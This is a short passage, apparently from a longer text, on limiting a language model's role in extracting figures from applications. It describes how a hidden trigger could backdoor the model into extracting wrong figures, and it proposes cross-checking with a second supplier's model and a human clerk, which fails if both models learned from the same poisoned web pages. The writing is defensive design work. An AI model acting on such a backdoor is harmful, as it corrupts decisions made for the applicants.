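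Having the language model only extract the figures for a small, verified model is even safer, because it limits what a backdoor could achieve. A trigger in the text could still make the language model extract the wrong figures. A second language model from an unrelated supplier could read the same application, and a clerk could handle any disagreement between the two. This would expose a backdoor in one supplier's model, unless both models had learned it from the same poisoned web pages.
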